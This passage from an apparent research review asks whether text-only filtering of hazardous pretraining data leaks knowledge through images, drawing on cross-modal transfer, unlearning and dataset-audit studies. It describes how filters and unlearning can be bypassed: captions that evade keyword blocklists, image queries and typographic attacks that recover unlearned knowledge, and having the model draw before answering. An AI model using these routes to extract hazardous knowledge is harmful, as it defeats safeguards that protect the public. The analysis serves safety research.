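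### Transfer, quantity and filter coverage

Sorted by subject, the premises on both sides are answers to the same three questions.

| Question | Leak view | Negligible-leak view |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer: does what a model learns from pixels change its answers in words? | Some of it does | Training often gives no direct reward for it, and it may not be available in words |
| Quantity: how much hazardous information is visual-only, and how much is enough? | Some techniques are easier to show, and huge datasets make rare images numerous | The decisive details are in text, and fragments do not make a procedure |
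| Filter coverage: how much of the visual material does the text filter remove anyway? | It misses images whose captions omit what they show | Nearby text usually gives the images away |

A simple model shows how the three answers combine. Let N be the number of training images that show a certain fact, c the share of them that the text filter removes, and τ the chance that one remaining image teaches the model the fact in a form it can put into words. If each image acts independently, the chance that the model can state the fact is

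P = 1 − (1 − τ)^(N(1 − c)).

If there are 1,000 photographs of the knot, a filter removes 90% of them, and τ is one in a thousand (all three numbers are invented), then 100 photographs remain and P is about 10%. A filter that removed 99% would lower P to about 1%. With 10,000 photographs and the 90% filter, P would be about 63%.

P is zero if no image shows the fact (N = 0), if the filter removes every image that does (c = 1), or if nothing passes from images into words (τ = 0). Any one of these conditions is enough for the negligible-leak view, but they are rarely met completely outside special cases such as a frozen language model. Otherwise, the factors can offset one another. Ten times as many photographs would make up for a transfer chance ten times lower, which is why the size of visual datasets is so important to the leak view.

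The same calculation supports the point about fragments. If a procedure depends on five facts that appear only in images, and the model has an independent 63% chance of learning each, it has about a 10% chance of learning all five. If the chance for each fact is 10%, the chance of learning all five is roughly one in 100,000. A user who is missing only one of the five still has a 63% or 10% chance of getting it from the model.

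Real images are not independent, and a thousand copies of one photograph probably teach a model less than a thousand different photographs. More importantly, coverage and transfer are linked because both depend on the text beside the image. A detailed caption would teach the model to describe the knot, but it would also make the image easier to filter out. The caption "step 4" gets past the filter but omits the knot's name, so little connects the photograph with a later question that uses the name. The images most likely to survive the filter are therefore often the least likely to help with a text-only query.

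The leak view depends on intermediate cases, where the text is enough to identify the subject but too little to trigger the filter. For example, a photograph captioned with only the knot's name would pass the two-keyword rule in *Deep Ignorance*, because the caption contains a single blocklisted word, and it would link the name directly to the picture. A caption with a regional name missing from the blocklist would also pass and provide the same link. The model might also connect a named photograph of the finished knot to an unnamed one of the half-tied rope by their appearance. How common such cases are matters more than the total number of hazardous images.

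### Text-only queries and image outputs

The answer could be different for a model that can generate images. The model does not have to put anything into words to draw the half-tied knot, so the leak view no longer depends on its most important premise. It depends instead on whether the model can draw what it has seen, and the models that Aerni and colleagues studied did this well while describing the same things badly. Someone could therefore consistently believe that images leak almost nothing into text answers and a good deal into drawings.

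The main premise of the negligible-leak view still holds here. A drawing can show which strand goes under, but a picture of the finished product does not reveal a temperature or a quantity. The user also needs a way to ask for the drawing, and a filter that removed every caption with the knot's name may have left the model unable to connect the name to the shape. A user who knows the wording of captions the filter missed could get around this, as the obscure phrase in the refusal experiment shows. For broader visual categories, the model may not need the filtered images to produce a picture, as the results in *No Safe Dose* suggest.

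An image in the query makes retrieval even easier, because the user can show the half-tied rope instead of naming it. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) introduces *UNLINK-VL*, a benchmark for unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Each fact appears both as a text-only question and as an equivalent question in which an image replaces the name of the person or thing. Researchers can then make a model forget the fact in one form and check whether it still answers in the other.

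Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, studied the same problem with hazardous knowledge in three vision-language models that connect images to text in different ways. Unlearning in one modality partly carried over to the other, more strongly in some directions than others. Even where unlearning in text strongly affected responses to image queries, attacks that changed how text looked within an image could easily recover the knowledge.

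Unlearning starts from a model that once had the knowledge, while a filtered model may never have learned it, so these results are of little use for estimating how much a filtered model would leak. They do show that a low score on text-only queries is poor evidence of what a model will reveal when given an image.

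## Does knowledge learned from images come out in words?

Researchers have tested the leak view's premise that knowledge learned from images comes out in words, using harmless facts such as the colour of a lemon or the face of an invented person. Some models answered correctly in words after learning from pictures, while others could draw something accurately but described it no better than chance. Most of the difference depends on which part of the fact the training text already contained.

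### The colours of everyday objects

People rarely write down what everyone can see, so a language model may train on thousands of mentions of lemons without learning that they are yellow. Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021), in *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, tested whether images could supply such facts. They chose 109 objects with a typical colour that at least 8 of 11 people agreed on. They then took about 4.7 million captions, paired with 2.9 million images, and removed every pair whose caption contained both one of the objects and a colour word. This was in effect text-only filtering of a harmless subject, and it removed about 6% of the captions. It would remove a photograph captioned "a yellow lemon" but keep one captioned "a lemon on a plate".

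Norlund and colleagues continued training BERT, an early language model, either on the filtered captions alone or on the captions and their images. They then asked for each object's colour in words, without a picture. The captions-only model got 46.0% right and the model with images got 54.1%. A captions-only model trained on the unfiltered data got 72.4%. If training without images can stand in for training on cleaned images, the share of the filter's effect that the images undid was

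R ≈ (54.1 − 46.0) / (72.4 − 46.0) ≈ 0.31.

This figure is rough, because each score had a standard deviation of 6 to 11 points across different wordings of the question, about as large as the gain from images. The filter also let some colour information through, since training on the filtered captions alone raised BERT's score from 25.2% to 46.0%. More importantly, colour is about the easiest visual fact to transfer. Almost any photograph of a lemon shows its colour, the caption often names the object, and the answer is one of 11 common words. Far fewer photographs show the route of a rope through a half-tied knot, and describing that route takes a sentence.

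In another version, the model used CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and text in a shared space, to turn the words of the question into something like an image vector before answering. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above that of the captions-only model trained on unfiltered data. However, CLIP had learned from its own unfiltered set of captioned images, so some of the colour knowledge may have come from text.

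In *Leveraging Visual Knowledge in Language Tasks*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied everyday knowledge more broadly. They trained language models on 250,000 image-caption pairs and tested them on five tasks, including one on physical common sense. Training with images helped most consistently when the model had only 64 or 128 examples of the task to learn from. Training on the captions alone could also help, so a model that improves after training on captioned images may not have learned anything from the images themselves.

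### Naming a person from a description

Wen and colleagues invented 100 people so that the facts about them could not have been in a model's earlier training data. Each person had a unique name, 100 training photographs made by an image generator, and 100 written descriptions in the tone of someone describing a friend. They kept one more photograph and one more description of each person for testing. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an openly released vision-language model, by training a small set of added weights. They trained one group of models to name the person shown in a photograph, and another to name the person from a written description.

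Both groups of models did almost perfectly in the form they had trained on and worse in the other. In Wen and colleagues' tabulated runs, the models trained on photographs named the right person from a description 62% to 68% of the time, while those trained on descriptions named the right person from a photograph 35% or 36% of the time. Random guessing among 100 names would succeed about 1% of the time, so what the models learned from photographs clearly affected their answers to questions in words.

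When the researchers repeated a single photograph of each person, accuracy fell after about 25 passes because the model was overfitting, or memorising that particular picture. Using a new photograph on each pass prevented this. Accuracy on descriptions kept rising after accuracy on photographs was close to 100%, so a developer who checked only image questions could conclude that the model had finished learning while its text answers were still improving.

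The 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models learned more than the 4-billion version in both modalities, but their transfer rate hardly changed. The transfer rate is how much accuracy rises in the target modality for a given rise in the source modality. A larger model might therefore leak more because it learns more from each image, even if it is no better at transferring that knowledge to text.

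Model size also made little difference in a related test. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the same things, and all 42 models tested scored lower, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The drop was only about 2.8 points smaller for models trained with ten times more computation. It averaged 10.1 points for models trained to reason before answering, compared with 25.5 for the others. The test measures how well a model reads a picture in the question, not how well it remembers one from training, but the results suggest that the kind of training may matter more than size. Findings from Gemma 3 may therefore not carry over to current reasoning models.

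Transfer between images and text improved when Wen and colleagues added similar photographs of invented people, paired with written descriptions. Captioned everyday photographs from COCO did not help, and neither did prompts telling the model to recall what it had learned in the other form. This is a problem for text-only filtering, because a filter that removes one knot will leave many well-described photographs of similar knots.

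However, the models trained on photographs received every name as text, and the test question described the person's appearance and asked only for the name. The models therefore never had to put anything they saw into words. The equivalent for the knot would be to train a model on photographs captioned with the knot's name, then describe the finished knot in words and ask what it is called. The answer could help someone identify the knot, but it would not tell them how to tie it.

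### Combining facts about the same person

Each invented person also had a three-digit favourite number, which Wen and colleagues used to test whether a model could combine two facts. The table shows how often models trained to name people from photographs gave the right number, depending on how they learned it and what information the question included.

| How the model learned the number | Question with a photograph | Question with a description | Question with the name |
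|---|---|---|---|
| From a description | 47% | 100% | 7% |
| From a photograph | 100% | 50% | 7% |
| From the name | 65% | 27% | 99% |

The model in the bottom row had learned to name a person from a photograph and to give the number that went with a name. It could also name the person from a description 64% of the time. If it had found the name and then used it to look up the number, it would have been right about 63% of the time (0.64 × 0.99). When asked for the number directly from a description, it was right 27% of the time. A model that had learned the names from descriptions was right only 11% of the time, although it was almost perfect on each fact separately.

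This supports the argument that scattered fragments do not make a usable procedure, but the model's failure is in combining facts, which the user could do instead. Someone who asked for the name first and the number second would get the right answer about 63% of the time. The protection is therefore weaker against a user who knows which small questions to ask.

The middle row is closer to the main question. The model learned both the name and the number from photographs of the same person, which connected the two facts. But when a question in words gave only the name, the model produced the right number just 7% of the time. A user asking about a knot by name would be in a similar position.

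### A number printed on the photographs

In all these tests, the training text contained the answer. A separate experiment comes closer to testing visual-only content. Wen and colleagues printed each person's favourite number on the training photographs but asked the model only for the name. The loss did not cover the images, and the number was never part of the correct answer.

They then tried direct extraction, which means getting the model to state the number. The success rate was near zero in all cases.

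Membership inference is a more sensitive test, because it checks for any effect of the training data on the model. The researchers printed either the person's own number or someone else's on a test photograph, then measured the model's loss on the name. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with the right number has a lower loss than a randomly chosen one with the wrong number. It would be about 0.5 if the model had retained nothing about the numbers, and 1 if photographs with the right number always had the lower loss. The AUC rose from about 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.70 after 100 passes.

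The model had therefore retained some link between people and numbers, but the researchers could detect it only by showing the model the number. Such a link would be of little use to someone asking an open question, though it might help someone who already had a short list of possible answers and access to the model's loss.

Each number also belonged to one person, so reading it could help the model predict the name, and training would strengthen the model's use of it. The rope's route in the photograph captioned "step 4" may not help the model predict the caption, in which case the model would probably learn it less well.

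### Things a model can draw but not describe

Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. A language model wrote a checklist for each poster and graded both outputs against it, and the researchers checked the results by hand. On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the checklist items and the drawings failed about 6%.

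Around three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were made-up or incorrect details, not omissions. The description of one Harry Potter poster included Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, who are not on it. All three appear in the film, so the model may have been filling gaps in its visual memory with details from text about the story. A text-filtered model might fill in a missing step in a procedure the same way and give a plausible but wrong answer.

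The comparison somewhat favored the drawings. When ChatGPT-5 produced several images, the researchers kept the most accurate one. The checklists also included details the model had invented in its own outputs, and only the descriptions contained major inventions. But with those items removed, one round of grading still had 43 failures out of 122 for the descriptions (35%) and 6 for the drawings (5%). A bigger limitation is that OpenAI has not made ChatGPT-5's internal design public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the drawing and writing parts share.

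In a more controlled test, Aerni and colleagues fine-tuned two openly released unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on 600 portraits of invented people. The models learned to draw each person from a name alone. Training changed only the language model's weights, so the new knowledge had to be stored there rather than in a separate image component. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions about each person's eyes, hair and accessories. The drawings matched the training portraits well, but the models' answers were only about a third as accurate as their drawings, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The models would probably have done worse on open-ended questions, because multiple-choice options give them some help.

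Harmon is generally not very good at answering text questions, which could have explained its failure. To check, the researchers replaced the person's name with a description of the portrait that gave the attributes in German. Harmon then did clearly better than guessing, so its weak language skills were only part of the problem.

Another experiment tested whether the models had only memorised pictures. Aerni and colleagues made 840 simple images and gave each colour, shape, position and background pattern an invented name. A triangle, for instance, was a "leamasifer". After training on 80% of the combinations, the models could accurately draw the rest, which means they had learned which visual feature each invented word referred to. They still did poorly when asked which ordinary word each invented word corresponded to. Janus-Pro put shapes in the correct position in about 97% of its drawings,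 but its accuracy on questions about the position words was below the 25% expected from guessing. On shape words it did somewhat better than guessing, at about 23% compared with 14%.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers test different directions. In the earlier one, Wen and colleagues trained models to go from what something looks like to its name, then tested whether they could name it from a written description. In the later one, Aerni and colleagues trained models to go from a thing's name to what it looks like, then tested whether they could describe it in words when given its name.

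Supplying the description makes the task easier because a vision-language model has already learned from captions that the phrase "pink hair" goes with pictures of pink hair. Once training has connected a name to a photograph, the model can get from a description of the same person to the name through the features that the description and photograph share. A model trained to draw a person from a name has no comparable help, because no training example required it to turn the name into words about the image.

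The shared features may also be fairly general. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) gave models text examples of a task, such as matching countries to their capitals. They copied the internal vector that the model formed from those examples and inserted it while the model was processing an image. One model then averaged 51% on six such tasks, compared with 18% when it received the same text examples in the prompt. Its representation of the task was similar for text and images, but the text and image embeddings stayed distinct. The result is only suggestive, because it concerns tasks given in the prompt, not facts learned in training. It is consistent with models sharing tasks across text and images more readily than the details of what they have seen.

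Language models have a similar problem within text, known as the reversal curse. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. Aerni and colleagues think the underlying cause is similar, because a web page is more likely to show a film's title next to its poster than next to a description of the poster. The 7% score on questions that gave only the person's name probably has the same explanation.

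For text-only filtering, the results on drawing and describing deserve more weight because the user wants the detail that is missing from the text, such as which strand the rope's free end passes under. The results on naming people matter more when the user can already describe an object and wants the model to identify it.

Both papers tested conditions very different from those of a real filtered model. They fine-tuned finished models on a few hundred people or shapes, whereas in pretraining a fact might appear in many different settings, mixed with far more text. They also tested knowledge of appearance instead of procedure. Transfer should be harder for a procedure such as tying a knot, where each step depends on the last, than for a single static attribute such as hair colour.

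### Facts that appear only in training images

The closest test of visual-only content is *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's shirt or the shape of a fictional badge. Each fact appeared in about 25 images, with captions that named the player or badge but left out the number or shape. A language model checked the captions for hints. The researchers then fine-tuned three unified models to generate these images and asked them about the facts using only text.

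| Model | Correct text answers after training on images | Correct drawings | Correct text answers after bridging examples | Correct answers when drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9% | 31.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6% | 54.0% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0% | 61.1% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Guessing would average about 16%, so only SenseNova-U1 beat it after training on the images alone. Li and colleagues describe this as direct but uneven transfer, which seems generous. The best single result was 68% on questions asking which of two fictional countries was larger, where guessing would average 50%. Guessing would reach 68% on 50 questions less than 1% of the time, but the study had 21 combinations of model and category, so one lucky score would not be very surprising.

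The models did worst on arbitrary details. SenseNova-U1 drew the correct shirt number 88% of the time and the correct book title 78% of the time, but never gave either correctly in words. Names and quantities printed inside images are therefore less of a problem for the negligible-leak view, because in these experiments, as with the favourite numbers, such details almost never came out in words. Training on whole scanned pages, as Zhang and colleagues did, could give a different result because each image contains much more text.

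The last two columns of the table are better evidence for the leak view. Li and colleagues split the invented players, badges and other items into two halves and gave the models extra examples for one half only. Some of these were ordinary questions and answers in text. In others, the model generated an image, described it and then answered. They then tested the models on the other half, where the facts still appeared only in images. SenseNova-U1 now got 84% of the badge shapes right, compared with 20% for guessing, and GLM-Omni got 64%.

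A text filter does not prevent this kind of bridging, because the remaining training data would contain many subjects that appear both in pictures and in detailed text. Learning to describe those might help the model describe the few that appear only in pictures. This agrees with the finding that matched captions improved transfer for invented people. However, no model could state the shirt numbers or book titles of the untaught half when answering directly in text.

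The bridging also seems to depend partly on the image loss. When Li and colleagues removed that loss from the combined drawing-and-answering examples, GLM-Omni's average fell from 26.9% to 13.7%. An adapter model, which cannot generate images, may therefore gain less from such examples.

Drawing before answering raised the averages again and helped with some of the arbitrary details. On shirt numbers, GLM-Omni went from 0% to 36% and SenseNova-U1 from 0% to 20%. The model draws the shirt and then reads the number from its own picture, so it no longer has to recall the number in words. The model has to produce an actual drawing, because Aerni and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise a poster before describing it did not help. A query still counts as text-only when the model draws first, since the user supplies only text and receives an answer in words. Modal aphasia is therefore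 a weak safeguard in a model that can draw as part of its reasoning, and a test of filtering should allow such a model to draw before it answers.

### Models trained on images from the start

The experiments described so far all added images to an existing model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* instead trained models with about 2.3 billion parameters from scratch on text and images together. One set of experiments used computer-generated scenes of simple objects, which let the researchers remove a concept from one kind of training and keep it in another. For example, a model might learn to draw yellow objects on request but never see a caption, question or answer containing the word "yellow" while learning to interpret images.

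When the researchers then showed this model a picture and asked about the missing colour, it did no better than a model never trained on the colour. Results for shapes, sizes and spatial relations were almost the same, and counting improved only slightly. Joint training from the start therefore does not ensure that a model can describe what it has learned to draw. Each question came with an image, so the experiment did not test recall from text-only queries. But if a model cannot name a colour in an image it has been given, it seems unlikely to do better from memory.

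However, the knowledge did help when the researchers trained the models for 2,000 more steps on data that included the missing colour or shape. Models that had already learned to draw it caught up faster than those that had never encountered it, and their average accuracy over those steps was 0.13 to 0.27 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A text-filtered model could therefore do badly on every text-only query and still be easier to retrain because of what it had learned from images. O'Brien and colleagues measured resistance to adversarial fine-tuning in models that had not been trained on images, and that resistance might be weaker in models that had learned to generate them.

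The evidence on video is much less direct. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also trained a model on equal amounts of ordinary text and instructional video, using eight frames from each clip. Its perplexity on text, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, was 0.052 higher than for a model trained on text alone. With photographs instead of video, the increase was 0.075. Learning from the visual data seems to have used a little of the capacity the model would otherwise have had for language. But average perplexity cannot show whether the model learned from a silent clip how someone's hands move when tying a knot. Researchers would have to ask the model about the movement in words.

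## How much hazardous knowledge is visual-only, and how much is enough?

Even if a model could put everything it saw into words, unfiltered images would matter only if enough of them showed something hazardous that the text left out. Whether enough do depends on how much visual-only hazardous content the training data contains (prevalence) and how much of it a model needs before its answers change (sufficiency). There is almost no direct evidence on prevalence, and the evidence on sufficiency comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

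### Audits of image datasets

No published audit appears to have counted how many images or videos in a training dataset convey weapons-relevant know-how. Researchers have audited image datasets mostly for sexual content, hate and stereotypes. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarises several audits of LAION, a family of very large datasets of captioned web images. One audit found thousands of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, which led to the dataset's withdrawal in December 2023. Others found high rates of hateful content, explicit images and racial slurs in two other LAION datasets.

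The nearest thing to a weapons audit is *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), which trained vision-language models to judge images against a written safety policy. One of the policy's nine categories is "weapons or substance abuse". When the researchers applied a model to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, it placed around 105,000 images (8%) in one of the nine categories. Many of the weapons images came from ImageNet classes such as "rifle" and "tank". A photograph of a tank doesn't explain how to build one, so the 8% figure is of little use for estimating how many images convey know-how.

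Broader definitions of harmful content have the same problem. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), an automated search of 1,743,042 pictures from the OpenImages dataset flagged 43,395 (2.5%) as potentially inappropriate. "Cartoon" and "poster" were prominent in the machine-written descriptions of the flagged pictures, which suggests that many were disturbing art. The search would probably not have flagged a technical diagram with no disturbing content.

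Some of the methods from these audits could help in a search for know-how. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) lists analyzing the images, analyzing the web addresses they came from, and checking for disagreement between an image and its alt-text. The last method comes closest to a search for visual-only content, but a caption can be incomplete without disagreeing with its image. For example, "Step 4" is an accurate caption for the photograph of the half-tied knot. Hash matching, one of the techniques behind the child abuse findings, compares images with a list of known ones, so an auditor looking for technical know-how would first have to assemble such a list.

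According to *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, or about 700 million image-text pairs, are duplicates. An audit that counted every copy would therefore overstate how many different things the dataset shows.

False alarms would be a bigger obstacle to an audit than computing time. The smaller model that Helff and colleagues released takes 0.075 seconds per image on a single A100, a common AI chip, so it could check a random sample of 10 million images in about nine days. Users can also rewrite the policy it applies, though whether it could recognise technical know-how is unknown. If one image in 100,000 were hazardous, the sample would contain about 100 hazardous images. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless images would add about 100,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for every hazardous image. Specialists would have to check every flagged image,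 and would end up with a collection of the most hazardous images in the sample.

That gives anyone who has done such an audit a good reason not to publish the details. The lack of a published audit is therefore weak evidence about how common the material is, and a developer may have private figures. Even less is known about video, since all the audits described here covered still images.

### What pictures add to written instructions

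No study appears to have measured how often scientific figures or laboratory videos show something useful that the accompanying text leaves out. Researchers could test this by asking specialists questions about a procedure after they have read only the captions and surrounding text, then asking again after they have seen the figures. Any improvement in their answers would measure what the figures added.

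Existing figure benchmarks don't measure how much hazardous knowledge appears only in images. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews the tests that AI companies use for biological risk, including FigQA, which tests whether a model can interpret biology figures. A model that passes may understand figures well, but its score doesn't show whether the same information was also in the text.

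Scientists' own accounts offer some support for the leak view. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by a virologist at the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, describes laboratory work as depending heavily on ambiguous results that people often judge by eye. Researchers then decide what to do next using knowledge they pick up in meetings and hallway conversations. The author recalls showing colleagues pictures of cells or gels and asking for advice.

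But those pictures showed the researcher's own experiment, and the colleagues gave their advice in words. A user could get similar help by uploading a photograph to a model that had learned the relevant biology entirely from text. Training images would matter only if they taught the model how to tell a good result from a bad one. Published figures may be less useful for this than their number suggests, because papers probably show far more successful experiments than failed ones.

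Some knowledge is missing from both text and pictures. Ho and Berg describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. One kind, somatic tacit knowledge, is physical skill acquired through practice. A video of someone tying the climbing knot shows where their hands go but not how much tension they feel in the rope. A video of a laboratory procedure may therefore also lack some of what the written protocol leaves out, which favours the negligible-leak view. Ho and Berg also note that expert virologists do not seem to consider a lack of somatic skill a much greater obstacle to misuse than other obstacles, such as a lack of access to a well-equipped laboratory.

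Tacit knowledge can also have a visible part that someone could describe with enough effort, such as how a surface looks when it is ready for the next step. The leak view is strongest for this kind of knowledge, because an image shows it and a text answer could convey it. No one knows how much of the hazardous knowledge in images is of this kind.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

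The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known attempt to measure this kind of practical laboratory knowledge. For each question, test-takers read about a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and must say what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but its developers left out a small amount of material they judged too hazardous.

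SecureBio recruited virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience, who submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 questions left, 221 (69%) included an image and 101 were text-only. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialisms. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the full test.

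Newer models have widened the gap. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full set, higher than every expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for a later OpenAI model.

The July 2026 version of the test has 279 questions, and 172 of them (62%) require an image. Beam's developers used only the other 107. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for choosing all the correct ones and no others. Tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, experts scored 21.1% on these text-only questions, Beam scored 52%, and the best of the 13 models tested scored 56.4%.

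These results show that models can answer difficult practical questions, with or without pictures, but they don't show where the models learned the answers. Answering a question about an image does not necessarily require knowledge learned from images. Suppose a question shows a photograph of a climbing knot that has slipped and asks what the climber did wrong. The model needs to see which side a strand is on and remember which side it belongs on. It could have learned where the strand belongs from a written manual.

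Conversely, a model might answer a text-only question about a slipping knot using something it learned from photographs. It might also have read the answer in a climbing forum or worked it out from general facts about rope, and its score would be the same in each case.

SecureBio infers that models have combined scattered information from papers, online forums and patents, including knowledge that individual experts had considered tacit. If so, more of this tacit knowledge is in text than the experts thought, which supports the view that the leak is negligible. But SecureBio did not test the inference by changing a model's training data, and papers and patents also contain figures.

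The share of VCT questions that require an image, 62%, is also a poor estimate of visual-only content, because the test's developers set out to test visual troubleshooting. It measures how often the person asking needs to supply a picture, not how often a training image contains something missing from the accompanying text.

The VCT would still be more useful than WMDP for detecting whether knowledge of how materials should look has leaked. Ho and Berg think many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz, while the VCT focuses on practical knowledge.

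### How much missed material is enough

To test how much hazardous content can get through a text filter before the filter stops working, Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their medical filter. They randomly switched some of the labels from their best token classifier, which left some medical tokens in the training data and removed some harmless ones. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error.

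If the classifier's accuracy is a and the chance of switching each label is r, the resulting error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Rathi and Radford's classifier had an error rate of 11% (an accuracy of 0.89) before they switched any labels. Switching 5% of the labels raises the error rate to about 15%, and switching 10% raises it to about 19%.

A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further increases mattered less once it was high. Rathi and Radford describe the relationship as a power law, so equal proportional increases in error have equal proportional effects. For example, an increase from 11% to 15% would weaken the filter by about the same factor as an increase from 22% to 30%.

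This favours the leak view, because it suggests that a fairly small amount of missed material can undo much of a good filter's effect. But the amount is small only relative to a large body of medical text. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, a 521-million-parameter model is trained on about 10 billion tokens. If a tenth of those were medical (an invented share), restoring 5% of them would put back about 50 million medical tokens. The experiment doesn't come close to showing that a few hundred examples are enough.

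The errors were also random, whereas a text-only filter's errors on images are systematic. Random switching puts back a few scattered words and fragments about every disease. A text-only filter could remove nearly everything written about climbing knots and still miss every photograph captioned "step 4". A model trained on what was left might know almost nothing about knots in general but have seen one step many times. Its average loss on text about knots might not reflect this, so the label-noise result may understate the risk for a specific fact that is easy to photograph.

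Rathi and Radford also found that they could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing much more text. Larger models lost less general ability, as they could learn more from the harmless text that remained. For images, a lower threshold helps only if the caption contains some hint of the subject.

Larger models may also need fewer examples, and Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable ones might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that a filter misses. Their own models were too small to test this. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents. Those snippets were text, so the example doesn't show that a model could learn as much from a few images or videos.

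There is less evidence on how many times a model needs to see a fact. Wen and colleagues note earlier findings that language models memorise a passage more reliably when it is repeated more often and when the model is larger. In their own experiments with invented people, a hundred varied photographs of each person were enough for substantial transfer, although the task was only to produce a name.

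Those hundred exposures came unusually close together. With 100 people and 16 examples in each training step, each person reappeared about every six steps. In pretraining, millions of unrelated examples could separate two photographs of the same knot, giving the model much more time to forget the first. The model was also fine-tuned on a single task, so nearly all of its training data trained it to connect faces with names.

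Li and colleagues' experiments with fictional players and badges are closer to visual-only content. After about 25 images per fact, two of the three models still did no better than chance at answering in words. The number of exposures needed clearly depends on what the model has to do with the fact, but no study appears to have measured it for a fact shown only in images during pretraining.

### An illustrative estimate

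A rough calculation shows how prevalence and transfer combine:

text-equivalent tokens = visual tokens × hazardous share × visual-only share × transfer rate

The hazardous share is the proportion of visual tokens that come from images of the hazardous subject. The visual-only share is the proportion of those tokens that show something missing from the text. The transfer rate converts these visual-only tokens into an equivalent amount of hazardous text.

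Suppose a developer trains a model on 1 trillion visual tokens, of which 0.001% are hazardous and 30% of those are visual-only. For the transfer rate, take 0.65, roughly the accuracy with which Wen and colleagues' models named people from descriptions after learning from photographs. The result is

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.3 × 0.65 = 1.95 million tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 305 million tokens of biology papers, or 156 times as much. The hazardous share would have to be about 0.16% to match that amount.

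Only the 0.65 and the 305 million come from experiments. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic concrete.

The result is very different if transfer is close to zero. The table keeps the trillion visual tokens and the 30% visual-only share but varies the transfer rate. Its last column uses a much lower benchmark, the roughly 100,000 tokens of medical articles that, as measured by loss, undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model.

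| Transfer rate | Text-equivalent tokens at a 0.001% hazardous share | Hazardous share needed to match 305 million tokens | Hazardous share needed to match 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.95 million | 0.16% | 0.00005% |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | Impossible (over 100%) | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

With a transfer rate of 0.65, the 1.95 million tokens are less than 1% of one benchmark and almost 20 times the other. Neither comparison shows whether the leak is negligible or serious, because the calculation treats several different quantities as interchangeable.

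The transfer rate is the weakest part of the estimate. A score of 0.65 means that the models named about 65 of 100 people after extensive training on photographs of them, not that a visual token teaches 65% as much as a text token. A model could reach 65% accuracy even if it needed a thousand times more visual tokens than text tokens to learn a fact. The score also comes from recognising a description, not from producing one.

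The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning are not a known threshold for recovery. Their filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one at the end, so full recovery on their questions may take more tokens, though recovery on another measure, or of a few important facts, may take far fewer. Fine-tuning also concentrates the relevant material at the end of training, whereas hazardous images would be spread thinly through a much longer run.

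A visual token could also be worth much more or much less than a text token, depending on the image and the encoder. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, scientific PDFs took up only a quarter as many tokens when encoded as page images as when parsed into text, so one visual token could carry several words' worth of print. In a photograph of a knot, however, most visual tokens may cover the table and the climber's sleeve rather than the knot.

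A token total also doesn't show how the images are divided among facts. If an image takes up 250 visual tokens (another assumption), a trillion tokens is 4 billion images. At the shares used above, 40,000 of them would be hazardous and 12,000 would show something visual-only. If those 12,000 were divided evenly among 500 facts, each fact would have 24 images, about the number in Li and colleagues' experiments. If they were divided among 10,000 facts, each would have about one, and the model would probably not learn most of the facts well enough to use them. If most of the images showed the same 20 facts, the model would see each fact hundreds of times. The estimate is 1.95 million tokens in all three cases.

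### Which uncertainty matters most

The hazardous share is the most uncertain of the four inputs because there is no measurement of it to start from. A developer knows how many visual tokens a model trained on, and the assumed visual-only share of 30% can be too low by at most a factor of about three, since it cannot exceed 100%. Helff and colleagues' safety categories include 8% of ImageNet images, which is 8,000 times the 0.001% hazardous share used in the estimate, and the true rate for usable know-how might be well below either figure.

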